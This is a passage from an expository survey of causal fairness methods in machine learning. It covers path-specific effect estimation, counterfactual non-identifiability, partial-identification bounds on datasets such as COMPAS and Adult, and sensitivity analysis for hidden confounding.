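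Chikahara and colleagues' estimator does not have this protection either. It uses only models of gender, so any error in those models carries over in full to a and b. A combined version would also need a model of the mediators, but it still would not need each person's noise.

### Measuring the right effect

A robust estimate helps only if it measures the unfair effect of the predictor in use. Nabi and Shpitser advised using estimators that do not depend on the outcome model, because the model that predicts best may not be correct. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3.01, they fitted an incorrect outcome model and constrained its estimated effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. A robust estimator that used the constrained coefficients still gave an effect of 3.07, and they concluded that the constraint had failed.

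The robust formula uses the recorded outcomes, so if the models of the mediator and the attribute are approximately correct, it returns the effect in the data, roughly 3, regardless of how fair the predictor is. The result of 3.07 is therefore weak evidence about the constrained model's fairness.

Nabi and Benkeser distinguish the unfair effect of the fitted predictor from the unfair effect in the data. The two differ when the outcome model is wrong, and their formula must subtract the predictor's effect to satisfy the constraint. They tested this on simulated data in which every true equation contained the product of two features and the unfair effect before correction was 0.96. When they left the product out of the outcome model, no version achieved the best possible accuracy. Two estimators that use the fitted predictor still brought its unfair effect to about zero in large samples. The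 version that weights recorded outcomes did not, and the one with the triply robust estimator also seemed to settle above zero, although less clearly. This qualifies the earlier advice, since the best estimator for measuring discrimination in the data may be the wrong one for removing it from a flawed predictor.

Chikahara and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the classifier's decisions instead of the recorded ones. Their classifier can be a poor model of past hiring without biasing the estimates of a and b.

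### When the data do not determine the two rates

All these estimators assume that no hidden common cause links the mediators to each other or to the outcome. Some effects cannot be estimated even when there are no hidden variables. Suppose the number of children affected strength, and the path A → D → Y were unfair but A → D → M → Y were fair. To compute b, one would have to give each person a man's number of children for the decision and a woman's number for strength. The result depends on how the two numbers are related in the same person, which cannot be learned from any dataset.

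Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses when the effect is not identifiable. The first is to measure the hidden variable or a good proxy for it. The second is to constrain a larger set of paths whose joint effect is identifiable, which works if the effects along all of them have the same sign. The third is to use upper and lower limits on the effect. They reject deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success".

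Chikahara and colleagues use limits. If a lies between l_a and u_a, and b lies between l_b and u_b, they replace the penalty with

u_b × (1 − l_a) + (1 − l_b) × u_a

This is never smaller than a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), so twice its value is still an upper bound on PIU. For a graph with one discrete mediator M, the limits come from work by Caleb Miles and colleagues. The rate b is the sum, over all values m of M, of the share of people who would have M = m as women and would be accepted as men with that value. The data give the shares who meet each condition, p and q, but not the share who meet both, which must lie between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Adding these limits over all values of m gives l_b and u_b.

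The resulting range can be very wide. If M has 20 equally common values and the classifier accepts 10% of people at each, b could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Requiring a useful guarantee then pushes the classifier even closer to making the same decision for everyone than before.

Chikahara and colleagues tested the extension on simulated data in which a hidden variable affects both the decision and an observed feature R. A also affects R, which affects both M and the decision. Only the direct path A → Y is unfair. The extension had a lower PIU than FIO and the original method, and it was 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.3% for FIO, 96.1% for the original method and 97.2% with no constraint. PSCF and Remove, which have no unfair effect when only the direct path is unfair, were 93.8% and 94.0% accurate. Chikahara and colleagues conclude that the extension balances fairness and accuracy better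 than PSCF and Remove.

However, the simulated equations imply that about 95.5% of applicants are hired. A rule that accepts everyone would have no unfair effect and would be about as accurate as the extension.

The hidden variable also causes no real difficulty in this test. When only the direct path is unfair, a woman keeps her recorded R and M in both worlds. One can run each woman's data through the classifier with A = 0 and again with A = 1, using the same random draw if the classifier is random, and count how often the decision changes. Gender is independent of everything hidden in this simulation, so the result for women is the PIU for the whole population, and no limits are needed. The paper's formula for b takes R from the men's distribution, which would suit a problem where A → R → Y is also unfair. A simulation of that problem, with hiring rates closer to a half, would be a harder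 test of the extension.

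## Models that fit the same data and disagree about individuals

A careful analyst could usually find signs of a missing term or a wrong noise equation, but other mismatches leave none. Two causal models can share the correct graph, fit unlimited data perfectly and still imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same person.

### A fair coin

Let D be a feature that is either 0 or 1, and suppose that the path A → D → Y is unfair. D(0) is the value of D a person would have if A were 0, and D(1) is the value if A were 1. Let U be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, independent of A.

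- Model 1: D(0) = U and D(1) = U
- Model 2: D(0) = U and D(1) = 1 − U

In both models, half of the women and half of the men have D = 1, so the data are identical. A classifier that accepts everyone with D = 1 accepts half of the population in each hypothetical world, so its mean unfair effect is zero under both models. But switching gender changes no one's decision under model 1 and everyone's under model 2, so PIU is 0 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. The conditional means also differ. Under model 2, the unfair effect is −1 for women with D = 1 and +1 for women with D = 0, while under model 1 it is 0 for both groups.

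PSCF would have to pick one of the models. If it learns model 1 when model 2 is true, it leaves men's features unchanged and all of the unfairness remains. If it learns model 2 when model 1 is true, it flips every man's D and turns a perfectly fair classifier into one with a PIU of 1. The penalty on dependent noise can't help it choose, because under either model the inferred noise takes its two values with equal probability for both genders.

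### Each person shows only one value

Data on women give the distribution of D(0), and data on men give the distribution of D(1). No record contains both values for the same person. The mean unfair effect in the example needs only the two separate distributions, but the conditional mean for women with D = 1 is

P(D(1) = 1 | D(0) = 1) − 1

which depends on how the two values go together. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that statisticians have traditionally avoided such cross-world quantities. They argue that any non-trivial claim about fairness to individuals requires them.

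A randomised experiment would not solve the problem, since it would still show only one of each person's two values. Dividing people into finer groups would not solve it either because, as Yan and colleagues point out, two people with the same recorded features can have different pairs of values.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that counterfactual fairness has this problem whenever the sensitive attribute affects the outcome through at least one mediator. The effect for people with given features is then not identifiable, even with a fully known graph and no hidden common causes. In their example, a company sets salaries by adding gender (A, 1 for men and 0 for women) to performance, and men perform one point worse on average. In one model, performance is −A + U, where U is individual noise that is symmetric around zero. The two effects of gender cancel, so everyone would earn the same salary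 if their gender were different. In another model, women's performance is still U but men's is −1 − U, which gives the same data because U is symmetric. A man with a performance of 1 has U = 2 in the first model, so as a woman he would have had a performance of 2 and the same salary. In the second model he has U = −2, so as a woman he would have had a performance of −2 and a salary four points lower.

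The models disagree about individuals because Model 2 replaces U by 1 − U for men only. Replacing it for everyone would leave the counterfactuals unchanged, because the same people would still be matched with the same counterparts. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove that when noise and feature correspond one to one, counterfactuals are identifiable exactly when all models that fit the data agree on the noise up to a relabelling that is the same for every value of the cause. They warn about neural networks that learn structural equations by fitting the observed distribution, as PSCF's autoencoder does. For noise with several dimensions, they give a general method for building another model that fits equally well but has different counterfactuals.

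### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Additive noise is one such assumption. If D = f(A, Q) + U, the effect of gender on D is f(1, Q) − f(0, Q), which can be estimated from data. In the coin example, this assumption selects model 1. Linear models with additive noise are a special case. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) cites Judea Pearl's result that counterfactuals in these models are identifiable once the coefficients are. Additive noise means that being a man shifts D by the same amount for all equally qualified people. We can partly test this, because D must then have the same spread among equally qualified men and women. But data from model 2 also pass this test, so passing it does little to confirm the assumption.

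A weaker assumption is that increasing the noise always moves the feature in the same direction, whatever the person's gender. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this is enough to determine counterfactuals for a continuous feature with one-dimensional noise, provided the noise is independent of the cause. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) also assumes a consistent direction and independent noise. Under these assumptions, people keep their rank. A woman who has more children than 80% of equally qualified women would, as a man, have had more children than 80% of equally qualified men. This gives the right counterfactuals for the earlier equation D = (1 + A) × U, where the additive model got some of them wrong.

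Assuming that people would keep their rank if their sex were different is a strong assumption. Suppose that ambition, the noise in the model, leads women to have fewer children and men to have more. The most ambitious women would then rank lowest among women in number of children, but would rank highest among men if they were male. No dataset of the usual kind could reveal this, because a model that preserves ranks can fit any distribution of D. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) makes a similar point about categorical variables, where the assumption restricts the possible counterfactuals but not the observed behaviour.

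For categorical variables, someone must also choose how to rank the categories. Marital status, a mediator on the unfair paths in the Adult experiments, has no natural order. Suppose half of the women are single and half married, while half of the men are married and half divorced. A married woman would have been divorced as a man if the order is single, married, divorced, but married if the order is married, single, divorced.

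Counterfactual predictions can have large errors when a model wrongly assumes that the noise always affects the outcome in the same direction. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) simulated mechanisms in which this direction either stayed fixed or flipped when another variable crossed a threshold. When the direction was fixed, the mean squared error of counterfactual predictions was 0.007 for an additive noise model and 0.002 for a model that preserves ranks. When it flipped, the error was 0.73 for both models.

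Kusner and colleagues argue that controlling only averages does not avoid this problem, because trusting that the averages hide no opposing effects is "just a counterfactual claim in disguise".

### The range over all compatible models

Instead of choosing one model, one can calculate the largest and smallest effect among all the models that fit. Wu and colleagues do this within their general scheme, where the auditor chooses which paths to count and which recorded facts, o, to hold fixed:

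P(accepted with A = 1 on the unfair paths and A = 0 elsewhere | o) − P(accepted with A = 0 on every path | o)

A decision is fair to the people described by o if the size of the effect is at most a chosen tolerance τ. Holding all features fixed and counting only indirect paths gives a standard for indirect discrimination against one individual, which Wu and colleagues say no one had studied before.

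Noise can take any form, so searching over all models seems hopeless. But if every variable has finitely many values, the noise matters only through the response it produces. A yes/no feature with gender as its only cause allows just four types of people:

| Type | D(0) | D(1) | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
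| Same as A | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Opposite of A | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The shares must add up to 1 and reproduce the observed data. Here the second and fourth must total 50% to match the women, and the second and third must total 50% to match the men. Both the effect and these constraints are linear in the shares, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the exact limits of the effect. For women with D = 1, the effect can be anything from −1 to 0. If 90% of each gender had D = 1 instead, at most 10% of people could be of the "opposite" type, and the effect would lie between −0.11 and 0. The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes/no variable with two yes/no causes has 16 types, and one with four has 65,536.

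Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four yes/no variables and a tolerance of 0.1. When they allowed for a hidden common cause, the ranges for all four groups were exactly 1 wide, as they would be if the counterfactual acceptance rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In a second simulation, all noise terms were independent. The mean unfair effect was 0.179, and the calculated range was 0.177 to 0.184. Effects for people with given features, this time along all paths together, were less certain:

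| Group | True effect | Range | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | undetermined |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.078 to −0.021 | fair |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.128 to 0.285 | unfair |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.011 to 0.150 | undetermined |

The group with by far the largest effect is one of the two that the method can't classify.

On the Adult data, Wu and colleagues reduced seven attributes to two values each and calculated a range for the effect of sex on income in each of eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. The ranges were between 0.04 and 0.27 wide. Four groups were clearly above the tolerance, one was within it and three were undetermined. An earlier method had given wider ranges for most groups, but the narrower ranges changed the result for only one group. The ranges don't include sampling error, because Wu and colleagues treated the sample as the whole population.

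### Sampling models for the COMPAS scores

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, sample from the compatible models instead of searching for the extremes. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer candidate graphs from the data with the FCI algorithm, and discard those that contradict background knowledge.
2. Start from random structural equations. Repeatedly assign each person a hidden state that could have produced their record, rebuild the equations to match, and redraw the distribution of hidden states. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of states is enough to represent any model with finitely many observed values.
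3. Calculate the fairness measure in each sampled model and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

They applied it to risk scores from COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. They kept 4,000 sampled models for each sensitive attribute (race, age and sex).

The inferred graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. The interval has zero width because of the graph, and sampling more models could not have changed it. Rho and colleagues attribute a gap of 23 to 28 percentage points between African-American and other defendants to hidden common causes. They argue that the gap is still unfair, because an algorithm might use something like a postcode to disadvantage African-American defendants.

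For age, the reported direct effect of being over 30 is negative, with an interval from −23.5 to +0.1 points that just includes zero. Another version of the effect supports the claim, since switching the direct path to "under 30" for people over 30 raises their chance of a high score by 3 to 45 points. But averaged over everyone, the direct effect of being over 30 is between −0.4 and +9.8 points.

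For sex, the interval for the indirect effect runs from −6 to +17 points, and Rho and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Their estimates for women with particular records show more. The table gives the change in the chance of a high score if a woman had been a man:

| Prior offences | Charge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Two or fewer | felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
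| More than two | misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| More than two | felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Two of the four intervals exclude zero, in opposite directions. The opposite signs may be partly an artefact of having only two categories of prior offences, though they look like opposing effects hidden by an average. If a woman's record would have been different as a man, it could only have moved down from the higher category or up from the lower one. Any sampled model in which some records change in each direction therefore pushes the effects for the two groups apart.

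The weight given to such models depends on the prior, the probabilities that the method assigns to models before using the data. In the coin example, the share of people whose D depends on gender could be anything from 0 to 1. If the prior treats all these values as equally likely, the 95% interval for PIU is 0.025 to 0.975, however large the dataset. This interval excludes the true value under both model 1 and model 2. Rho and colleagues explain that their 95% refers to the cases among models that fit the data, and they suggest using the minimum and maximum of the samples to approximate the worst case. In their simulation, the intervals contained the true effects, but they had generated the true model at random, which made an extreme model unlikely.

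### When an interval includes zero

If an interval contains zero, at least one compatible model has no effect of the kind measured. Whether the group can be called fair depends on the rest of the interval. One Adult group has a range of −0.036 to 0.098, so its effect is within the tolerance of 0.1 whichever model is true. Another has a range of −0.073 to 0.198, and calling it fair would be a mistake because models with an effect almost twice the tolerance fit the same data. A third group's range, 0.001 to 0.159, excludes zero, so every compatible model has some effect. But that effect could be negligible, and a little sampling error could bring zero back into the range.

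Plečko and Bareinboim's audit procedure reports "no evidence" of discrimination when a confidence interval includes zero. That wording is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding of fairness. An employer who wants to show that a rule is fair needs the whole interval to be within the tolerance, while someone alleging discrimination needs the whole interval to be outside it.

An interval can be wide because the sample is small or because models that fit the same data disagree. Yan and colleagues separate these causes in data from an experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. They estimate that between 4% and 94% of adults had worse mental health because of the change in neighbourhood poverty. The standard errors of these limits are 4 and 2 percentage points, so a much larger experiment would leave the range almost as wide. The range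 for adults whose mental health worsened through other pathways was narrower, at 32% to 46%. After allowing for sampling error, that share was still at least 27%, although the average effect on adults' mental health was favourable. These shares count any worsening, however slight.

A narrow interval can also mislead if it is for the wrong quantity. In the coin example, the data determine that the mean unfair effect is exactly zero, but PIU could still be 1.

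If an auditor cannot rule out either model, the employer could look for a rule that is fair under both. Kusner and colleagues mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once. In the coin example, exact fairness under model 1 requires treating women and men with the same D alike. Model 2 requires treating a woman with D = 1 like a man with D = 0, and a woman with D = 0 like a man with D = 1. Only rules that ignore D meet both requirements, so any accuracy D could have added is lost.

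## A hidden common cause in the law school model

A range that covers every model compatible with the data can be too wide to be useful, partly because it includes models with implausibly strong hidden influences. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead assumes a violation of the model's assumptions of a certain size, such as a hidden common cause of limited strength, and works out how wrong the result could be. The analyst repeats this for larger and larger violations, then asks an expert which sizes are plausible.

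*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for counterfactual fairness, which counts all causal paths together. In its main example, a hidden cause affects two features of law students. A short calculation shows that such a cause can leave counterfactual fairness intact while causing serious errors in a method that treats some paths as fair and others as unfair.

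### The guessed model and the confounded model

The task is to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades G and their admission test score L, with race as the sensitive attribute A. Race affects both features, and earlier grades also affect the test score:

G = f_G(A) + U_G

L = f_L(A, G) + U_L

In the guessed model, the two noise terms are independent. In the confounded model, they have a joint normal distribution with correlation p. A correlation would arise if something unrecorded, such as how well a student copes with exams, affected both G and L. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the data cannot determine p, so they try one value after another. For each value they measure unfairness as follows:

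1. Fit the guessed model, infer each student's noise terms and train a predictor that uses only these. It is counterfactually fair if the guessed model is right.
2. Fit the confounded model to the same data, with p fixed at the chosen value.
3. Use the confounded model to compute what each student's G and L would have been with a different A. These count as the true counterfactuals.
4. Infer noise terms from the counterfactual features with the guessed model, as an unsuspecting employer or university would, and make a prediction from them.
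5. Square the difference between this prediction and the student's original one, then average over all students.

Kilbertus and colleagues set a limit on the size of the correlation and look for the worst case within it. With two features, they report that the worst case is at the limit. With three or more, each pair of noise terms has its own correlation, and setting them all to the limit may be impossible. For example, if one noise term is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, that correlation cannot exceed about 0.71.

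The search therefore uses gradient ascent. The program starts with a set of correlations, refits the confounded model, calculates how the unfairness would change with each correlation, and adjusts them all in the direction that increases the unfairness. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it may understate the worst case. It also doesn't guarantee that the correlations it finds can all hold at once.

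### Results for law students and health workers

On the law school data, the measured unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from 0. It rose only slightly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then more steeply beyond that. Negative correlations did less harm than positive ones.

The second dataset was a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. Kilbertus and colleagues predicted overall health from staff members' satisfaction with their organisation, manager and job, again with race as A. They allowed all three noise terms to be correlated. As the budget grew, the worst-case unfairness again rose early, levelled off, then increased slightly at the end.

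For comparison, they trained two standard predictors, one on all the features and one on all except race. On both datasets, both scored worse than the counterfactually fair predictor did at any correlation tested.

However, the comparison uses two different measures. A standard predictor's score is the average squared distance between its predictions and the fair predictor's, whereas the fair predictor's score is the change in its own predictions when A changes. For the predictor that uses race, this difference favours the standard predictor, at least in a linear model. Suppose average first-year grades differ by 1 between two groups, one of which has 20% of the students. Changing A changes the standard predictor's output by 1 for everyone, so its squared change is 1, but its average squared distance from the fair predictor is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Scoring both predictors by their own change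 would therefore have strengthened the result.

### A correct total and a wrong split

Let the equations be linear, with equal noise variances:

G = g·A + U_G

L = a·A + b·G + U_L

The direct effect of A on L is a, the effect through G is b·g, and the total effect is a + b·g. Suppose g = 1, a = b = 0.5 and p = 0.3. The direct effect and the effect through G are then both 0.5.

A regression of L on A and G doesn't recover these numbers. Compare two students with the same earlier grades, one with A = 1 and one with A = 0. The first got a boost of 1 from A, so their U_G must be lower by 1 to give the same G. Because the noise terms are correlated, their U_L is also lower, by 0.3 on average. The direct advantage of 0.5 on the test therefore appears as a gap of only 0.2. In general, the regression reports

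direct effect: a − p·g

effect through G: (b + p)·g

The errors cancel in the total but not in either part. If the direct path A → L is unfair (because the test itself favours one group, say) and the path through earlier grades is fair, a correction should subtract 0.5 from L when A = 1. It subtracts 0.2 instead, so 0.3 remains:

| Correlation p | Reported direct effect | Reported effect through G | Reported total | Left in L after removing the direct path |
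|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

At p = 0.5, an auditor would find no direct discrimination in the test, although direct discrimination accounts for half of the gap in test scores. At p = 0.7, the auditor would conclude that the test favours the other group. If instead the path through G is unfair and the direct path is fair, the correction subtracts too much when p is positive.

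The error is the same for everyone with A = 1, so the mean unfair effect on the score is also wrong. In the earlier linear model, the errors from the missing term averaged to zero. Checking the mean with the same regression would not reveal the problem, because the regression's estimate of the direct effect is wrong. A larger sample would not help either, because all the rows in the table can fit the same data perfectly.

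In this linear case, path-specific fairness is more fragile than counterfactual fairness, which the hidden common cause does not affect. When A changes from 0 to 1 along every path, G and L each rise by 1. Under the guessed model, the inferred noise in L is L − 0.2A − 0.8G, which changes by 1 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0. A predictor that uses only the inferred noise therefore gives a student and their counterfactual counterpart the same prediction at any correlation.

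### What changes with non-linear equations

Kilbertus and colleagues used polynomials instead of straight lines, so the direct effect of A on L can depend on a student's earlier grades. The cancellation still holds in most of these models. With a hidden common cause, the regression for L learns

f_L(A, G) + k × (G − f_G(A))

where k is p times the ratio of the noise in L to the noise in G. What remains as inferred noise is U_L − k × U_G. This contains no A, so it is the same for a student and their counterpart. The split between the paths is still wrong, and the reported direct effect is too small by k × (f_G(1) − f_G(0)) at every level of grades.

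The argument requires polynomials that can represent the extra term, and those in the study can if they include A and G themselves. If Kilbertus and colleagues had fitted both models by ordinary maximum likelihood, the measured unfairness would have been zero at every correlation. But they added a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. It can shrink them differently in the two models, so the models can give different totals. The unfairness in their charts therefore probably comes from this penalty or from incomplete optimisation, and is not direct evidence of how much harm a hidden common cause does.

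Kilbertus and colleagues had suspected that a small model misspecification caused the early rise. Kilbertus (2021) no longer gives this explanation in the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. Kilbertus notes there that unfairness should be zero at p = 0 apart from numerical errors, and that numerical instability could explain the rise above 0.9.

A hidden cause could still harm counterfactual fairness if the model's functions were too restrictive. For example, if the noise in L depended nonlinearly on the noise in G but the model for L were linear, the regression could not fit the extra term, and the inferred noise would depend on A.

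Both accounts also sketch a path-specific version of the method, in which the predictor uses the inferred noise of a feature on an unfair path and the recorded value of a feature on a fair path. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test this version. In the linear example, it would use the inferred noise in L and the recorded G. Switching A along the direct path raises L by 0.5, but at p = 0.3 the model subtracts only 0.2, so the inferred noise rises by 0.3. If the predictor gives this noise a weight of 1, the squared change in the prediction is 0.09 at p = 0.3, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.9. This version of the test would have measured an effect of the hidden cause itself.

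### Hidden causes of the sensitive attribute

Other hidden causes affect the sensitive attribute as well as a feature or the outcome. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of a bank that doesn't want its loan decisions to depend on whether an applicant is an immigrant worker. Race may affect both immigrant status and credit history, but laws in some countries forbid the bank to record it. A comparison of immigrants with other applicants then mixes the effect of immigrant status with that of race. The estimate of the total effect is therefore wrong too, so the problem threatens counterfactual fairness as much as path-specific fairness.

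Schröder and colleagues consider three effects. The direct effect runs from A to the outcome Y, and the indirect effect runs through a mediator M. The spurious effect is the part of the gap between groups that A does not cause, for example because a background feature Z is related to both A and Y. For each effect they allow a separate hidden cause, which A shares with Y, M or Z. They exclude hidden causes shared by two mediators or by a mediator and the outcome, so their bounds don't cover the law school problem. The method of Kilbertus and colleagues allows only correlated noise between features, so it doesn't cover the hidden causes that Schröder and colleagues allow.

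A number Γ of at least 1 measures the strength of a hidden cause. If Γ is 2, knowing the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds that a person with given observed features has A = 1.

For example, suppose that half of the defendants with a certain background are non-white, and that 40% of the non-white defendants and 20% of the white ones have a prior conviction. With no hidden cause, being non-white would raise the chance of a prior conviction by 20 percentage points. With Γ = 2, between 30% and 55% of these defendants would have a prior conviction if all of them were non-white, and between 15% and 30% if all of them were white. The effect of race on prior convictions is therefore between 0 and 40 percentage points. If a predictor adds five months to a sentence for a prior conviction, the average indirect effect of race is between zero and two months.

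Schröder and colleagues derive the corresponding bounds for all three effects and prove that these bounds are the narrowest possible under their assumptions. They then train a neural network to predict as accurately as it can while keeping both bounds on each effect within a chosen distance of zero. The decision rule is known, so training needs a value of Γ only for the mediator.

### Training against the worst case

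They tested the method on simulated data with binary A, Z, M and Y, drawing 20,000 records for each of several "confounding levels" from 1 to 4. They compared a standard predictor, a fair predictor that assumes no hidden cause, and their robust predictor. The table shows the average bounds over five runs at level 2, with a hidden cause shared by A and Y:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
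|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair, assuming no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The robust predictor has the smallest effects, but the hidden cause may not explain the difference. Both fair predictors had a target of at most 0.02 for each effect. The ordinary fair predictor's direct effect lies entirely above 0.02, so it seems to have missed its target even under its assumption of no hidden cause. Its direct effect also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

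Another problem is that the hidden variable barely differs between people in the printed equations, and it must differ to act as a common cause. The equations draw it from a normal distribution whose mean is the confounding level and whose variance is about 0.018, so raising the level only shifts the variable for everybody. A rough calculation gives a bias in the direct effect of less than half a percentage point at any level. Yet Schröder and colleagues report that estimates ignoring the hidden cause differ from the true effects. Either their code differs from the printed equations or the discrepancy has another source.

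Robustness also cost accuracy. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A coin toss scores 0.5. With a hidden cause shared by A and Y, the results were:

| Confounding level | Standard | Fair, assuming no hidden cause | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.523 |
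| 4 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.575 |

At level 3, the robust predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. A predictor that ignores all the features has no direct or indirect effect under any causal model, so small effects are much less impressive when accuracy is this low. The robust predictor lost the least accuracy at level 2, the level whose effects appear in the earlier table. When A shared the hidden cause with M instead, the robust predictor scored between 0.69 and 0.74, while the ordinary fair predictor scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

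Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offences from a US survey of inmates, with race as A and prior sentences as the mediator. The standard predictor gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white offenders, while the robust predictor gave both groups similar sentences. The mean squared error rose from 3.24 to 4.96. Most of this increase seems to come from requiring fairness at all, because raising Γ from 1 to 4 added very little error. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, and similar average sentences do not show that the effect along each path is small. The data include only sentences of up to a year, and this selection can make noise depend on A.

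### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't guess the strength of a hidden cause can find how strong it would need to be to change the conclusion. In the example with prior convictions, Γ = 2 is the smallest value that brings the lower limit of the indirect effect to zero. Schröder and colleagues suggest reporting this value. An expert can then compare it with the influence of recorded variables.

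*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) applies this reasoning to a gap in suicidal thoughts between groups of young people. It estimates how much a change in parental support would reduce the gap. A hidden cause that biased the estimate by 0.042 could cancel the estimated reduction. For the change to close the whole gap, the bias would have to be 0.252, six times as large. The study considers a hidden cause that strong unlikely, so it concludes that changing parental support would reduce the gap modestly at best.

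A finding of discrimination can survive such a test. In one audit, *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* sets a compliance limit of 0.05 and varies the strength of a hidden cause from 0 to 1.5. At the maximum strength, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.21, so the finding of non-compliance stands. In an analysis of a forbidden direct effect of sex, the lower bound stays at or above 0.172 at every strength tested. These results are more reassuring if the strengths tested are large for the data in question.

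Several recent methods deal with a hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome. Such a cause can distort an audit of past decisions, but not the unfair effect of a known decision rule, since the rule uses only recorded features. But the same methods also apply when one mediator affects another, as G affects L, with the second mediator treated as the outcome.

*MediPFN* (2026) bounds the bias in an indirect effect by the product of two numbers. The first is the hidden cause's largest effect on the outcome. The second is the largest difference between the two groups in how common the hidden cause is, among people with the same value of the mediator. In one simulated setting these are 1.563 and 0.213, so the bias is at most 0.33. In the law school example, suppose that being good at exams adds one point to L and is 30 percentage points rarer when A = 1, among students with the same earlier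 grades. The product is 0.3, which is the error in the split at p = 0.3. Both numbers are known in the simulation because they come from its equations, but an auditor would have to guess them.

Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, object to describing a hidden cause by a single number, such as the correlation between noise terms that Imai and colleagues introduced for mediation in 2010. The problem may be worse in one group than in the other, or at some values of the mediator. They derive a separate limit for each group and each value of the mediator:

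error ≤ √(v × (γ − 1))

Here v is the variance in the average outcome due to the hidden cause, and γ is the largest factor by which knowing a person's mediator value can raise the probability of any value of the hidden cause. If v is 0.04 and γ is 1.25, the error is at most 0.1. The direct effect involves one such error for each group, so it could be wrong by as much as 0.2. The bound assumes that A is effectively random, as in an experiment, which rules out the hidden causes that Schröder and colleagues study.

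Auditors could sometimes avoid the problem by treating several mediators as one block. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a software tool that does this. Its standard model makes no assumptions about how the mediators within the block affect each other, but it assumes that no hidden causes link the block to other groups of variables. In the law school example, G and L would form one block, and the wrong split between them would not matter. This works only if people judge all the paths through the block alike, so it can't help an auditor who considers the test unfair and earlier grades fair.

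### Other flaws in the data

A hidden common cause is only one reason to doubt a fairness measurement. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard datasets for three other flaws. In 69% of the datasets, the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the real one, as when a performance review stands in for the quality of an employee's work. Selection into the dataset is a problem in 85%. The same share have outcomes affected by a separate policy, such as a bank's interest rates, which influence whether borrowers repay. Every dataset has at least one of these flaws, and about 60% have all three.

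Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues draw each flaw as part of a causal graph, limit how large the flaw can be, and compute the largest and smallest values a fairness measure could take. They mostly study measures that compare groups, such as equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups. They trained a classifier on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds. When they then allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the upper limit on unfairness reached the highest value the measure can take.

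Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions, was the most robust measure they tested. Neither it nor the unfair effect of a known decision rule is calculated from recorded outcomes. Errors in those outcomes can make the rule itself worse, but they cannot distort either measure, whereas selection can distort both.

The results of such an analysis can depend on a single arrow in the graph. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the recorded outcome misses people who reoffended without being caught. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues allowed the chance of being caught to depend on a defendant's other features, which gave a range of possible false negative rates. When they removed the arrow representing this dependence, the range shrank to a single value. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with an analysis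 that assumes as little as possible.

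## A wrong or uncertain causal graph

All the methods described so far start from a causal graph. If one arrow in the graph is missing or points the wrong way, the estimated unfair effect can be zero while the actual effect remains large.

### One reversed arrow

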